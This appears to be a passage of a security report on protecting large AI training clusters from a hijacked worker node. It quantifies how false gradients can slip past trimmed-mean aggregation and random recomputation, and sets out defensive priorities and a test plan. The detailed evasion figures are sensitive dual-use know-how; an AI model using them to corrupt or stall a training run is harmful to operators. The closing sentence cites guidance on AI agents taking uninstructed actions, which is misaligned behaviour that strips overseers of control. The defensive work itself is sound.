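### One compromised host with everything in place

Suppose an attacker takes over the operating system of node 77 during the run. The training software uses a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest values, and every shard has a second owner. Four spare nodes each recompute one node's work per step. The cluster saves a signed checkpoint every 30 minutes, and workers have certificates that last one hour. TEEs protect only the certificate issuer, the verifier and the checkpoint signer.

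The right-hand column shows the same attack on a cluster where all the nodes share one secret instead of having their own identities.

| Part of the blast radius | All measures in place | Shared secret instead of workload identity |
|---|---|---|
| Code the attacker can run | Anything on node 77, plus three methods on the coordinator | The same, plus start, save and stop commands to the other 1,016 workers |
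| Model state it can read | The 17.5 billion parameters of node 77's stage | The whole model, from checkpoint storage |
| State it can change | Node 77's memory, its own buffers on 33 peers and its new checkpoint files | Also the buffers that those peers reserve for other senders |
| Gradient influence | One replica out of 32 | As many replicas as it claims to be |
| Ability to stall the run | The whole run, until removal | The whole run, repeatedly, from any machine that has the secret |
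| Time to removal | Minutes for crude attacks, about 25 minutes for steady false gradients, unknown for an attacker who only reads | Longer, because the operator has to replace the secret on every node |

At NCCL's default of 4 MiB per buffer, the buffers on other nodes total only about 1 GiB, since each of node 77's eight GPUs has about 33 peers.

With the trimmed mean, a very large false gradient has little effect. The attacker does best by sending values near the top of the honest range or anywhere above it. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, this shifts the result for each parameter by about 0.07 standard deviations per step. Ordinary noise in the average is larger, at about 0.18 standard deviations, but the attacker's shift is always in the same direction, so its total exceeds the accumulated noise after about seven steps.

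The spare nodes recompute each node's work with probability 1/32 per step. If an attacker cheats at every step, these checks have a 99% chance of catching it within 146 steps, or about 25 minutes if a step takes ten seconds. By then the attacker's push adds up to about ten standard deviations, compared with roughly two for the noise, so the operator still has to return to a clean checkpoint after removing the node.

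No measure prevents node 77 from stalling the run by not responding. One stall wastes up to 810 GPU-hours, counting NCCL's ten-minute timeout, the 454 seconds ByteDance needed to set up a job on 128 machines, and up to 30 minutes of lost training. A shorter timeout reduces the loss but may also stop the run during a slow checkpoint.

An attacker who does the assigned computation correctly and only copies parameters could stay for weeks and pass attestation at every renewal. The operator may be most likely to detect this attacker through a refused request. Training workers never need to call one another's control methods, so the operator should investigate even one attempt.

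Removing workload identity weakens almost every row of the table, even if the other measures keep running. Leaving out the second shard owners does more limited damage, but the attacker could then change 547 million parameters in all 32 replicas, and neither the trimmed mean nor recomputing the forward and backward passes would reveal the change.

A second owner's check also fails if the attacker controls both machines. If 128 nodes form 64 fixed pairs that check each other's shards, the chance that two randomly compromised nodes are a pair is 64 in 8,128, or 0.8%. If each node's eight shards instead have second owners on eight different nodes, the chance that one compromised node checks a shard of the other can reach 12.6%. Fixed pairs are therefore safer, and the two nodes in each pair should be in different racks.

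### What to adopt first

The best order depends on who controls the machines. Each column starts with the steps that remove the most risk for the least cost.

| Order | Single-owner cluster | Rented multi-tenant cluster | Open network of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove unused services, add message caps and staging buffers, and isolate the management network | Rent whole servers, remove unused services and add message caps | Exchange only fixed-format files, through relay servers |
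| 2 | Signed checkpoints in write-once storage | Encrypted, signed checkpoints, with a copy outside the provider | Keep checkpoints and final parameters on trusted machines |
| 3 | Workload identity, method permissions and measured boot | Attestation, workload identity and method permissions | Robust aggregation |
| 4 | Second shard owners and spare nodes for recomputation | A TEE, if the job fits on one server | Random recomputation, with bans for cheating |
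| 5 | Robust aggregation | Second shard owners and recomputation | Identities that are costly to replace |
| 6 | TEEs for the most sensitive services | Robust aggregation | Attestation, where the hardware supports it |

A single owner can make the first group of changes with little more than engineers' time. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, studied gaps in existing standards in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). It recommends treating the management network as Tier-0, the most privileged part of the system, and warns that a compromise there can cascade across a cluster.

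Checkpoints come next because they help after accidents as well as attacks and need relatively little storage. Workload identity takes more work, since engineers have to set up an issuer and change the training software. The spare nodes require extra hardware. Robust aggregation comes late because it replaces a heavily tuned all-reduce and requires the team to retest the optimizer, and there is little evidence that it works at this scale. An owner who expects a hijacked worker to target gradients should add robust aggregation earlier.

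A tenant usually cannot set switch rules, inspect firmware or guard the building. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma", in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their parameters, and the operator needs protection from both groups' code. They warn that a GPU may still hold one customer's data when the next starts using it. They also cite research in which Rowhammer-style attacks, which disturb stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, made models much less accurate.

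Renting whole servers removes the risk from other customers who share a GPU at the same time. The tenant should also ask how the provider clears GPU memory, and overwrite that memory before returning a server. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, contains requirements that tenants can put in a contract. It requires platforms to keep each tenant within a preset quota and to prevent other tenants from using the same allocation. It recommends hardware-based isolation but does not require it.

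TEEs rank higher for tenants because someone else's staff control the host, but TEEs are still impractical for jobs that span many servers.

In an open network, anyone can join under many names and open their own machine, so identity and attestation provide much less protection. The defense has to rely mainly on checking the numbers that workers submit. Robust aggregation comes before recomputation because it used much less computing power in Gorbunov and colleagues' tests. Bans work only if new identities are hard to get. One way to make them harder to get is to require each newcomer to complete a period of checked work before its gradients count.

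### A test plan

The operator should attack the cluster with a worker that has valid credentials.

| Test | Pass criterion | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|
| A valid worker calls a method reserved for the coordinator | The receiver refuses before decoding the arguments and logs the caller's identity | Live cluster with a harmless test method; isolated copy for real stop commands |
| A valid worker sends the coordinator an oversized message, then more messages than its quota | The coordinator closes the connection, its memory use barely changes, and it misses no heartbeats from other workers | Isolated copy |
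| One replica multiplies its gradient by 32, then by 1,000 | For every parameter, the combined value stays within the honest range, and the loss stays within normal variation | Isolated copy |
| One replica multiplies its gradient by −0.1 | Recomputation identifies the node in at least 19 of 20 attacks, each within 146 steps | Isolated copy |
| A pipeline stage sends zeros, then flips 1% of the signs in its activation gradients | Statistical checks flag the zeros within ten steps, recomputation finds the flipped signs, and neither blames another node | Isolated copy |
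| A shard owner changes one parameter | The other replicas reject the update in the same step | Isolated copy |
| A worker reconnects with a revoked certificate | The coordinator, issuer, key store and storage system all refuse it | Live cluster, using a spare outside the run |
| The operator revokes a worker that already has open connections | All its connections close within a minute, and its old RDMA keys no longer work | Isolated copy |

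The operator should run a test on an isolated copy of the cluster if a failed defense could crash a worker or damage the model. The copy needs its own coordinator, storage and certificate issuer, with no route to the live cluster. Sixteen nodes can hold four complete replicas, laid out as they are in the live cluster, and a seventeenth can do the recomputation. Running these 17 nodes for a day uses 3,264 GPU-hours. The operator can borrow them from the main cluster before the training run begins.

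The copy should keep the production checking rate of 1/32 per node. If the seventeenth node checked one of the four replicas at every step, it would find attackers eight times as often as the real system. The test also needs repeated trials because the checks are random. A system that catches each attacker within 146 steps with 99% probability would pass the 19-out-of-20 criterion about 98% of the time.

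False alarms need a separate test because each one could remove a healthy node. A three-month run with ten-second steps and four checks per step involves about 3.1 million comparisons, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would flag healthy nodes about three times. The operator should run the copy for several days without an attack, then require a second check before evicting a node for a single small mismatch.

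The plan should end with a full recovery drill in which staff remove a node, admit a spare and restart from the checkpoint saved before a simulated attack. The drill passes if the switches isolate the node on all four networks within a minute, the checkpoint's hashes match its signed manifest, and training resumes within a time limit the team set beforehand. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends written playbooks for checkpoint poisoning and other AI incidents, including those that take a long time to recover from. Operators should repeat the drill and the other tests after any major change to firmware, training software or network layout.

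### How the design compares with official guidance

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, Special Publication 800-239, was published on 27 July 2026, and comments are due by 25 September. NIST's publication page lists no later version. The draft contains only recommendations. ETSI's specification, published in May, contains both requirements, marked "shall", and recommendations, marked "should". The Foundation for American Innovation has no official role, but it is the only one of the three to focus on training centers with a single owner.

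Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. They recommend continuously authenticating and authorizing every user, device and application, and monitoring communication between processes. ETSI requires least privilege, requires verified authorization for anyone who uses the platform's resources, and bans remote access to accounts with full administrator rights. Its detailed isolation rules separate one tenant from another. All 1,024 workers in the example belong to the same tenant, so a cluster could satisfy those rules and still let one worker overwrite another's buffers.

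According to the Foundation for American Innovation, part of this gap arises because current standards are written for networks where operators can inspect traffic at certain points, and the fast networks between GPUs have no such points. The foundation suggests starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and documenting where these networks need different controls. The method permissions, RDMA keys and switch rules in the example cluster would fit in that document.

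The integrity rules mostly concern software and hardware. ETSI requires secure boot but mentions remote attestation only as an example of a way to meet that requirement. It recommends checking a model's integrity before using it to answer requests, which would not detect a false update during training. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing and hardware roots of trust (components such as TPMs that these checks rely on). For silent data corruption, they suggest hardware screening, software checks and redundancy. These could also expose some deliberate errors, although their draft does not present them as a defense against a hijacked worker.

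ETSI's specification requires a platform to restore training "to the time point of system abnormality" after either an error or an attack. This suits a crash, but after an attack the operator has to restore a state from before the compromise began. Guo and Tomlinson describe a faster method in which surviving nodes recompute only the part of a step that a failed node lost. This saves work after a hardware fault, but after an attack it would preserve any earlier damage.

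An informative annex to ETSI's specification also recommends using a server's baseboard management controller to run the recovery system. An operator who does this has to protect the controllers especially well, because an attacker who takes one over could interfere with recovery too.

Neither official document explains how to judge a worker's gradient, activation or parameter update. Guo and Tomlinson treat poisoning as a problem of training data, suppliers and insiders. ETSI requires platforms to detect abnormalities in chips, servers and networks, but a false gradient can come from a node that looks healthy at all three levels. The Foundation for American Innovation identifies the lack of a shared vocabulary for poisoned training runs as a gap, but its near-term recommendations don't include checking the values workers send. An operator could follow all this guidance and still average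 in a hijacked worker's gradient without checking it.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions they were not instructed to take. According to the National Law Review, the practices include rebuilding from verified baselines and testing containment before a restart. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving training data, models and their underlying infrastructure.
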